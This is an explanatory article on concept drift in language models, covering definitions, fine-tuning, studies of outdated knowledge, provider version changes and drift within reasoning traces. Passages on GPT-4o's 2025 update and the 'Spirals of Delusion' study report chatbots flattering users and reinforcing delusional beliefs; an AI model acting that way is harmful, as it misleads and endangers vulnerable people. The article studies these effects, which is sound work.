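# Concept drift in deployed language models: how shifts in data and training alter reasoning and fine-tuned behaviour

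## What does concept drift mean for a language model tuned to a new domain?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answers. A machine-learning model learns that relation from past examples and does not update it after deployment. Spam filters and demand forecasts therefore lose accuracy when spammers or customers change their habits. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades.

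Researchers studied concept drift in other systems before they studied it in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, which it computes from the text so far using its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Hospitals and companies now take a general language model and train it further for one domain, such as reading chest X-rays. This fine-tuning trains the model on the domain's rules as they stood when somebody collected the examples. The rules may change afterwards, and the model changes whenever somebody tunes it again. Researchers call both changes "drift", and they also use the word for several other things.

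### The classical definition

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The joint distribution $P_t(x,y)$ gives the probability, at time $t$, of meeting each pair of the two. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, count any change in this distribution as drift:

$$P_t(x,y) \neq P_{t+1}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution splits into two factors, $P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$, where $P_t(x)$ describes which inputs arrive and $P_t(y \mid x)$ describes which answer is correct for a given input. In covariate shift, only $P(x)$ changes. In concept drift proper, often called real drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) illustrates covariate shift with a business whose customers come from new demographic groups. Its example of concept drift proper is a tax authority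 whose law changes, so that the same taxpayer no longer counts as compliant. The two kinds of change often occur together.

Label shift is defined by splitting the same distribution the other way, as $P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$, which *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) gives alongside the first factoring. The share of each answer changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) uses the example of influenza, whose cases rise and fall with the season. Suppose, with made-up figures for illustration, that 90% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of everyone else does. When 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.32. When 30% have it, the probability is 0.79. The best answer to whether a patient with a fever has influenza changes from no to yes, even though influenza causes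 the same symptoms as before. Label shift is therefore not independent of the other two, because, as Webb and colleagues point out, $P(y)$ cannot change unless $P(x)$ or $P(y \mid x)$ also changes.

Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, notes how little agreement there has been and reserves "concept drift" for a change in $P(y \mid x)$. *CaDrift* (2026) calls that same change "distributional shift", a phrase others use for any change. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) extend "concept shift" to cover new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained on dogs and cats. For a tuned model, the strict sense, in which the correct answer to the same input changes, deserves the most attention because more training on the old examples cannot fix the problem.

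### A threshold moves from 140 to 130

The medical definition of hypertension is a clear example of concept drift. In 2017, American heart associations lowered the threshold from a blood pressure of 140/90 to 130/80, as the medical digest NEJM Clinician recounts. The 2025 guideline kept the new criteria, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). The example here uses only the first number, the systolic pressure.

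In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 have readings of 140 or above, 20 have readings from 130 to 139, and 50 have readings below 130. A model tuned on records from before 2017 has learned the old threshold of 140 and labels all 100 correctly. When the guideline lowers the threshold to 130, the patients' readings stay the same, so $P(x)$ has not changed. The model has not changed either, but it is now wrong on 20 patients. All 20 errors are missed cases, because the model still identifies only 30 of the 50 patients who now count as hypertensive.

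Webb and colleagues use the term drift scope for the part of the input range where the answer has changed, which here is the band from 130 to 139. The number of errors depends on how many patients fall in that band. In a clinic with 40 such patients in every 100, the same rule change would cause 40 errors.

Covariate shift can produce the same number of errors for a different reason. If another model applies the current rule but misreads half of all handwritten charts, it makes 2 errors when 4 charts in 100 are handwritten, and 20 when a new referring hospital raises that number to 40. An engineer who sees only the error count cannot tell this case from the guideline case, and the remedies conflict. Training on old handwritten charts with their correct labels would help the model that misreads them, but training on old labels for patients at 135 would reinforce the other model's mistake.

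Drift also differs in timing. If every clinic adopts the new threshold on the same day, the drift is sudden. If some clinics switch before others, a model that serves all of them receives labels from both rules for a while, and the drift is gradual. Webb and colleagues describe gradual drift as a mixture of $(1-f)$ parts of the old concept to $f$ parts of the new, with $f$ rising from 0 to 1. At $f = 0.5$, the old rule errs on about 10 of the 100 patients. Lu and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift, in which the concept passes through intermediate stages, as it would if the threshold fell from 140 to 138 to 136.

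In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, so it is worth keeping old models. *Learning from Data Streams* does not count an expected cycle as drift, because a regular pattern such as hot summers is part of the concept. Webb and colleagues do count seasonal changes as drift. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the model receives the date. If it does, a single fixed relation between inputs and outputs can cover the whole year.

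These categories grew up in data-stream learning, which studies how systems can predict new records from earlier ones as records arrive one after another. Lu and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift to the observation that examples that look like noise at one time may carry information at another. According to Webb and colleagues, theorists in the 1980s defined a concept as a set of objects, and one version of that definition did not allow two patients with identical measurements to have different diagnoses. Later researchers defined concepts using probabilities, and a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues proposed the joint distribution that Webb's group and Lu's both adopted. Statisticians who worked with fixed datasets studied the same problem under the name dataset shift.

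### How a general model becomes a tuned one

Language models add something that the classical picture lacks. Between the input and the answer, many of them write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought: the text in which the model works through the problem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer, and treat the model as a distribution $\pi(z,y \mid x)$. It helps to keep the two letters apart. $P$ describes the world and its correct answers; $\pi$ describes what the model does. The chance that the model gives a particular answer is a sum over every trace that could lead there:

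$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

Two models can therefore agree on every answer and reason quite differently.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to fit a general model to a domain. In-context learning puts instructions or examples into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them.

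Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For each example, the trainer computes the penalty $-\ln \pi(z,y \mid x)$, which is large when the model assigns the example a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. If the examples include reasoning traces ($z$), the model learns to imitate those as well as the outputs ($y$). It also learns whatever rule the examples follow, so a model trained on hypertension diagnoses from 2015 learns the systolic threshold of 140 mmHg used at the time.

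Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model using rewards or preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own traces and answers, and an automatic check scores them. The simplest check gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the trace. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored facts about a user disturb a model's reasoning, tries both online reinforcement learning, with a reward for following a reference line of reasoning, and DPO on a prepared set of pairs.

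DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen earlier version that is usually the output of SFT. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.2 and the rejected output 0.4, and after some training both are at 0.3. The preferred output's probability is now 1.5 times its reference value, and the rejected output's is 0.75 times. DPO increases the logarithm of the ratio between these two factors, which started at 0 and is now $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the preferred output is still correct, so if the guideline changes after the annotators have made their choices, DPO still favours the old answer.

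Two chest X-ray systems follow the usual order of training, which starts with SFT. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) applies SFT to Qwen2VL-7B, a general model for images and text, using examples with and without reasoning, and then adds reinforcement learning that also rewards the reasoning process. *CheXPO* (2025) reports SFT on 544,000 examples and then DPO on 20,000 pairs, which raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3%.

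### Measuring how far a model has moved

Both training and drift research need a number for the distance between two distributions, and most authors use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_y A(y)\,\ln\frac{A(y)}{B(y)}$$

An example with two outcomes shows how the divergence behaves. For a patient at 135, the reference model answers "hypertension" with probability 0.1 and "normal" with probability 0.9. After tuning, the model gives each answer with probability 0.5. The divergence from the tuned model to the reference model is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, about 0.51. In the other direction it is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)$, about 0.37. The direction matters most when one of the probabilities is tiny. If the reference model had given "hypertension" a probability of 0.001, the first divergence would have been 2.76, and it grows without limit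 as that probability approaches zero.

Authors compute KL divergence in different directions. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) puts the model in training first and the reference model second. Sullivan and Koller put human language first and the model second. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when they are for the same pair of distributions. Webb and colleagues preferred the Hellinger distance, a symmetric measure that stays between 0 and 1.

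In training, the divergence often serves as a brake. The objective in the momentum paper is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the patient at 135 under the new guideline, the correct answer is "hypertension". At $\gamma = 0.1$ the best policy gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it does so only 45% of the time, because moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty more than the reward. The penalty doesn't distinguish between forgetting something useful and unlearning an obsolete rule. A large KL divergence therefore shows that a model has changed a lot, but not whether it has become worse.

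### Three things that go by the name of drift

Suppose a clinic discovers that its model classifies a reading of 135 as normal, but under the current guideline it is not. The error could have three quite different causes.

A guideline may have been revised since the model was tuned, so that $P(y \mid x)$ is no longer what it was during tuning. This is concept drift in the classical sense. The definition also covers users who change their minds, if $y$ stands for the response they prefer. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests that case with artificial preference data in which the labels switch from one scoring model to another, either at a single point or gradually. Ordinary DPO, which does not account for the age of a label, failed to learn the current preferences as the share of training pairs with reversed preferences grew.

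Alternatively, the model may have changed. The clinic's model applied 130 correctly until somebody tuned it for another task or the provider updated it. In this case, $P$ is the same but $\pi$ has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for unintended changes like this, which can occur even when the clinic's software still calls the same address. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) examines changes in a model's general tendencies after fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller's language drift is also a change in the model, since it concerns how far training moves a model's wording from human language.

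The classical definition does not cover any of these, because the correct answers have not changed. It would cover them if $y$ stood for the model's output instead of the correct answer. But the inequality would then count repairs as drift along with faults, including retraining the clinic's model from 140 to 130.

The third possibility is that neither the world nor the weights have changed, and the reasoning went wrong while the model was writing this answer. Perhaps the model called the reading "borderline" early in the trace, then based its conclusion on that word instead of the number. Yang, Lu and Yu (2025), in *Walking the Tightrope*, treat such cases as concept drift by viewing the tokens of a trace as a data stream, with position in the text standing in for time. This stretches the term further than the other two possibilities do. In the classical setting, a change in the distribution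 means that the model's knowledge is out of date, but each new token in a trace is supposed to change what the model predicts next, so the change is a fault only if it leads away from the evidence. "Reasoning drift" is a safer name for the faulty kind, and *DRIFTLENS* already uses it for reasoning that irrelevant personal details have pushed off course. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies a related effect over a whole conversation, in which responses move away from the user's original instructions.

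Ordinary randomness can look like any of these. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on each of two unmodified models, sometimes with small changes of wording, and called the variation in responses drift. When the prompt is repeated exactly, though, the simplest explanation is that the responses are random draws from the same unchanged distribution. The clinic needs to know how much answers vary between identical runs before it blames the guideline or the provider, because a difference between Monday's answers and Friday's means little if two runs on Monday differ just as much.

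## How much do language models drift once they are deployed?

A deployed model can lose accuracy because the world has changed, or behave differently because its provider has altered it. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by asking an unchanged model about facts from different dates. They detect changes by the provider by asking the same questions again some months later.

### Facts newer than the training data

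Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) and Luu and colleagues (2022) tested language models on text newer than their training data and found that performance worsened as the gap grew. Current models show a similar effect. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public that month. The models had to answer from their weights, without documents or web access. Nine of the ten models in the main test did significantly worse on later months. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, correctly answered 37.0% of the questions about January 2025 and 27.2% of those about February. Guessing would score 25%.

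The effect can be much larger for facts that a model recalls well. Li and colleagues asked four models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for 87.33% of the results published before its financial knowledge began to decline, and for 31.33% of those published after that knowledge reached its lowest point.

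Li and colleagues put the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and subtracted its decline from those of the other models, to separate the effect of ageing from the possibility that later quarters might be harder to guess. After this adjustment, Sol's fall was 46.67 points, while Claude Haiku 5.5's fall of almost 11 points nearly disappeared. This is covariate shift, because the questions were new but the model weights and the correct answer to each question stayed fixed.

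Many tests lack such a comparison. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, nine models scored between 6 and 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Grok 4.7 fell the most, from 56.5% to 32.0%. But its stated training data run to June 2026 and cover the period of the newest puzzles, so ageing is unlikely to explain the fall. The newer puzzles may be harder.

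A provider's stated knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge should end, is also a rough guide to when ageing begins. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), providers publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, and a model may know about events from a few months later. Sol's stated cutoff is February 2026, but Li and colleagues found that its financial knowledge did not reach its low point until June. A model's knowledge can also decline before the stated date. Cohere gives July 2024 for its model Command R+, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the breaks in that model's knowledge at May 2022 and February 2023.

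### Answers that go out of date

Medical questions can be more dangerous, because the model may have learned an answer that used to be right. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, changed its verdict. For example, Cochrane's 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but its 2019 review found that they may help a little. This is concept drift in the strict sense, because the correct answer to the same question changed.

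Eight models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. A model choosing at random would do so a third of the time, so these rates are not strong evidence that the models had memorised old reviews. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, but by less than 5 points on F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both wrong verdicts and missed ones.

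*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because its test distinguishes outdated answers from other mistakes. The test has 721 questions based on revised clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that neither version of the guideline made, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05% and the other two together only 2.87%, so most of its wrong answers had once been correct.

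Their results also suggest that a model's knowledge can become less complete well before its cutoff. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new recommendations appear less often in the training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. Vladika and colleagues found some support for this in the public training data of OLMo 2, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. *KoAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for new Korean words. Models were more accurate on older words and on words mentioned more often in a large body of text. After the researchers accounted for mentions, accuracy was still about 3.5 points higher for each year of a word's age, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

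Including the date in the question does not fully solve the problem. Guan and colleagues named the year of the guideline in each question, so each had a fixed correct answer. When asked for the recommendation in an older guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. They often failed to match a recommendation to its year, which matters to anyone who uses them to interpret old medical records.

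### How much retrieval helps

Retrieval adds documents to the prompt so the model does not have to rely on its weights. Vladika and colleagues tried a simple version on five general-purpose models. For each of the 512 questions, they searched the medical database PubMed and added the abstract of the first result. F1 on the newest verdicts rose by between 3 and 16 points. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained the most, rising from 26.0 to 42.2, the highest score any of the five reached.

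More elaborate search does not reliably work better. When Guan and colleagues connected models to tools that can run their own searches, the effect ranged from a 3.15% loss to a 14.14% gain. A search can return an old paper, and even when it returns a current one, the model can still answer from what it learned in training. The five models Vladika and colleagues tested date from May 2024 to January 2025, so newer models may make better use of the documents.

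The finance experiment gives some reason for optimism about supplying models with current material. Li and colleagues also had their models forecast earnings from recent company results and official guidance. The forecasts were worse for the later period, but on the main measure of error, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts worsened slightly more than those of the four newer models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Forecasting is a different task from recall, so this does not measure how much retrieval would recover. It suggests, though, that a model can forget, or never learn, recent facts without becoming noticeably worse at using the facts it is given.

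### When the users change

Users can also start asking for different things. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a Microsoft office product with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent engineers from reading the requests, so a language model inside the protected system labels each one by features such as its purpose, tone and desired output. The engineers can then compare the mix of labels with the mix in their test questions.

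If most test questions ask for reports but users now ask mainly for presentations, the test score is a poor measure of the quality users experience. Levit and colleagues' alignment score measures this mismatch in $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs. It does not measure how many answers have become wrong, and a large change in requests may do no harm if the model handles the new ones well. The evidence that changing use makes a language model less accurate is therefore much weaker than the evidence that its knowledge becomes outdated.

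### The same name, a different model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its most famous test asked whether a number, such as 17,077, was prime. The correct answer does not change over time, so a different answer to the same question must come from the model or from chance. Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June.

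The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% even if it could not identify primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". They argued that the model's usual answer had changed while its ability had stayed the same.

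In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues balanced the test by adding 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 still labelled almost every number composite, which was correct for about half of them. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the original figures greatly exaggerated the decline, but a large decline remained.

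Most of the drop in GPT-4's accuracy between March and June came from a change in its reasoning trace. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but its average response shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, just enough for the answer. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap than with the step-by-step prompt.

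It is unclear how well the March version could test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to traces in which it listed a number's possible divisors and then stated that none worked, without doing the divisions. They also excluded composites with a factor below 30 from their test set, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor that small, and more than half are even. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and answered "prime" by default for the rest, which would explain why it did well on the random composites and badly on those without small factors.

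The coding test shows even more clearly that performance can fall while ability improves. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. Software that ran the model's output directly would still have broken.

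Average scores can hide changes too. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. To check how much answers vary by chance, Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between the two versions. ChatLog, an earlier project they cite, followed ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found smaller shifts, mostly below 5%.

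### A reversal in two months

Chen and colleagues compared model versions with dates in their names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ChatGPT-5 under a single name in OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the model. The study examined how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. GPT-5 then counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

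In August 2025, a project called SpiralBench found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same openings in October, they found more helpful behaviour than harmful. They describe the reversal as similar in size to the original imbalance, although their human graders found only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful in October. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing procedure caused the reversal.

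The study's design cannot show what OpenAI changed. The model name used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently runs, so new weights are an obvious possibility. A different system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) or a new safety filter could also have changed the responses. The conversations add some uncertainty too, because the simulated user responds to what ChatGPT writes, and a small difference in an early reply can grow over the next 19 turns. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out, neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' reports the smallest change it could reliably detect.

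In the best-known case of drift, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and many users complained that its excessive flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, made it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledged the change, so nobody has to infer it from test scores. However, Kirgis and colleagues rely on complaints and OpenAI's statement, and do not measure how much more sycophantic the model became.

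Users do not always welcome a change that researchers would call an improvement. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Yet when Kirgis and colleagues tested both models on the ordinary ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5.

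Customers can avoid many unexpected changes by choosing a dated version of a model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that the vast majority of providers do not change a version's weights after release. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, then required developers to move to a newer one. A dated version's knowledge also isn't updated after training ends, so a hospital that stays with one still has to supply new guidelines itself.

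## How does a small change in the reasoning become a different answer?

GPT-4's results on prime numbers got worse mainly because it stopped writing out its reasoning. A much smaller change in the reasoning can sometimes reverse an answer too, because of how a model produces text.

### One word conditions everything after it

For a model that reads images as well as text, Yang and colleagues write the choice of token number $j$ as

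$$t_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v, l, t_{<j})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $l$ is the written prompt and $t_{<j}$ is every token written so far. Once a token is sampled, it becomes part of the input for all later ones. In ordinary generation the model cannot delete it and can only correct it in later tokens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is describing a pale patch on a chest X-ray, and its next word will be "opacity" with probability 0.51 or "shadow" with probability 0.49. The model goes on to diagnose pneumonia with probability 0.8 after "opacity" and 0.2 after "shadow". Before the word appears, the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis is $0.51 \times 0.8 + 0.49 \times 0.2$, or about 0.51. A near-random choice between two similar words then raises that chance to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2.

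Two runs on this X-ray would disagree about half the time. Even if both wrote "opacity", they would still disagree 32% of the time, so the choice of word does not explain all of the disagreement.

Developers can remove the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Repeated runs then give the same output, but a tiny change to the model can have a larger effect. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "opacity" from 0.51 to 0.49. A model that samples its words will diagnose pneumonia 49% of the time instead of 51%, while a greedy model will switch to "shadow" in every run, which may also reverse its diagnosis every time.

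Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for real forks like this in GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each token in a response, they substituted other likely tokens and had the model finish the response many times. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, when a wrong answer, Mia Sara, suddenly became more likely. Some of these "forking tokens" were words that obviously mattered, such as the current year in a question about the British head of state, while others were punctuation marks.

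*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) illustrates how a small change in the reasoning can change the answer, using three school maths problems and a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In one problem, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the experimenters reduced the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the correct answer. "Invited" had already been among the model's top three choices before the adjustment.

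*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) gives some idea of how often small changes spread. In an experiment on Qwen-3.5-4B, the experimenters suppressed a single word of a maths question, chosen because it seemed inert. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of responses, and the final answer changed in 23.0%. In just over half of the responses, the first word to differ was an ordinary one rather than a number, name or logical term. More answers went from wrong to right (13.5%) than from right to wrong (4.6%), so a change in the reasoning is not always harmful. These rates probably overstate the effect of one chance word in the reasoning, because the experimenters kept the word suppressed throughout the response.

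Many wrong answers have no single turning point. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how the likelihood of a given final answer changed during the reasoning. Models were rarely locked into a wrong answer from the start. The one "thinking" model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, reached its wrong answers gradually more often than suddenly.

### Compounding and repair

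The simplest account of gradual failure treats a trace as a series of steps that must all be correct. If each step is correct with probability 0.98, then 30 steps are all correct with probability $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.55. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *When Thinking Drifts*, a study of models that answer questions about videos. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, a trace of $T$ steps is free of errors with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. They approximate this as $1 - T\varepsilon$, which makes the probability of failure proportional to length. The approximation holds only while $T\varepsilon$ is small. In the example above, it gives 0.40 instead of 0.55.

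The exact figure depends on two assumptions that don't hold for real traces. The first is that steps fail independently. Suppose that no step ever fails on half of the questions, and that each step on the other half succeeds with probability 0.96. The average is still 0.98, but now about 65% of traces are free of errors, because the failures are concentrated in the hard questions. The second assumption is that every step matters equally. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), replacing tokens that a test had identified as critical improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

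Self-correction makes the biggest difference. If the model in the first example corrected nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate would fall to 0.002 per step, and 94% of its traces would contain no uncorrected errors.

Luo and colleagues argue that once a trace contains a false detail, everything later depends on it and recovery is "nearly impossible". von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found otherwise for text. They took traces that had led nine open models to correct answers in maths, science and logic, and altered them at five points by inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, depending on the condition. The same model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

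In most conditions the models recovered on nearly every problem. Damage near the start of a trace hurt more than damage near the end, and small models recovered less often than large ones. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so models may be worse at repairing errors on problems they find difficult.

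Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the altered trace, and little on which model had written it. When QwQ-32B continued traces from the smallest model, it reached the correct answer in most of its attempts on 97.1% of the problems. The smallest model did so on 65.3% of the problems with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's.

After most kinds of tampering, the models wrote phrases such as "wait" and began to check what they had written. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed this kind of doubt. The share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the trace, however, doubt fell to about 7% and stayed low, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any of the inserted errors. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed the hesitation, and the models continued in the same confident style.

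When a model chooses between "opacity" and "shadow", there may be nothing to prompt a check, because a near-synonym looks normal. A Wikipedia paragraph about slavery in the middle of an algebra problem is easier to detect because it is out of place.

Some damage in ordinary traces is also hard to repair. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies tokens in maths solutions where the chance of eventual success drops sharply. Deleting the first such token and letting the model continue rescued many failed traces. When the experimenters kept it, 64 fresh continuations were enough to find a correct answer in some settings, but in others the success rate was as low as 67%. Yet one trace by Qwen3-4B contained two of these tokens and still reached the right answer, after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself. The 0.55 from simple compounding is therefore best read as an illustration of how length adds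 risk, not as a prediction of how often a model will fail.

### A definition of drift within the trace

To treat a trace as a data stream, Yang and colleagues describe the reasoning at position $j$ as a state

$$s_j = (t_{<j}, z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the model's predicted distribution over final results, given the tokens so far. (Sullivan and Koller used $z$ for the trace itself.) Drift occurs if the joint distribution changes between one position and the next:

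$$\exists i: P_i(t,z) \neq P_{i+1}(t,z), \qquad P_i(t,z) = P_i(t)\,P_i(z \mid t)$$

The first factor, $P(t)$, is the probability of the text. In the invented X-ray example, it covers the nearly even choice between two words. The second factor, $P(z \mid t)$, is the probability of the result given that text, and it accounts for the gap between 0.8 and 0.2.

The image does not appear in this formula, although the model sees it while choosing every token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Endogenous Reasoning*, put it in:

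$$P_i(t,z \mid v) = P_i(t \mid v)\,P_i(z \mid t,v)$$

They call the first factor "perception grounding" and the second "thinking consistency". The split is useful because it separates wrong descriptions of the X-ray from wrong diagnoses that follow a correct description. They call the fault "endogenous" drift because it arises while the model is writing.

The inequality is, however, far too broad to define a fault. Read literally, it holds for every trace, because adding a token always changes the text. Even if we count only changes in the predicted result, good reasoning also satisfies it. Suppose a model is unsure whether a patient with a systolic pressure of 135 has hypertension. It then writes that the current threshold is 130, and the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.95. This improvement counts as drift under the definition, while a model that settled on "normal"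 at the first token and never reconsidered would show no drift in its predicted result.

Large, sudden changes are common when reasoning works. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the predicted answer jumped would therefore flag a lot of good reasoning.

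The model's internal probabilities cannot show which jumps are harmful. In the X-ray example, "opacity" helps if the patient has pneumonia and does harm if not, but the figures are 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires the correct diagnosis, or at least a standard for what the image supports. Yang and colleagues supply such a standard in training by preferring a radiologist's report to a counterfactual trace, so the radiologist, rather than the definition, determines which drift is beneficial and which is harmful.

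### "Lung opacity" and "opacity"

Both papers by Yang's group use the same X-ray to illustrate drift. The group had tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with DPO on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. The model's reasoning trace included the sentence "Asymmetric lung opacity in the right middle lobe is concerning for pneumonia." After "Asymmetric", the model was about equally likely to write "lung opacity" or just "opacity". When "opacity" replaced "lung opacity", the model reversed its conclusions on pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

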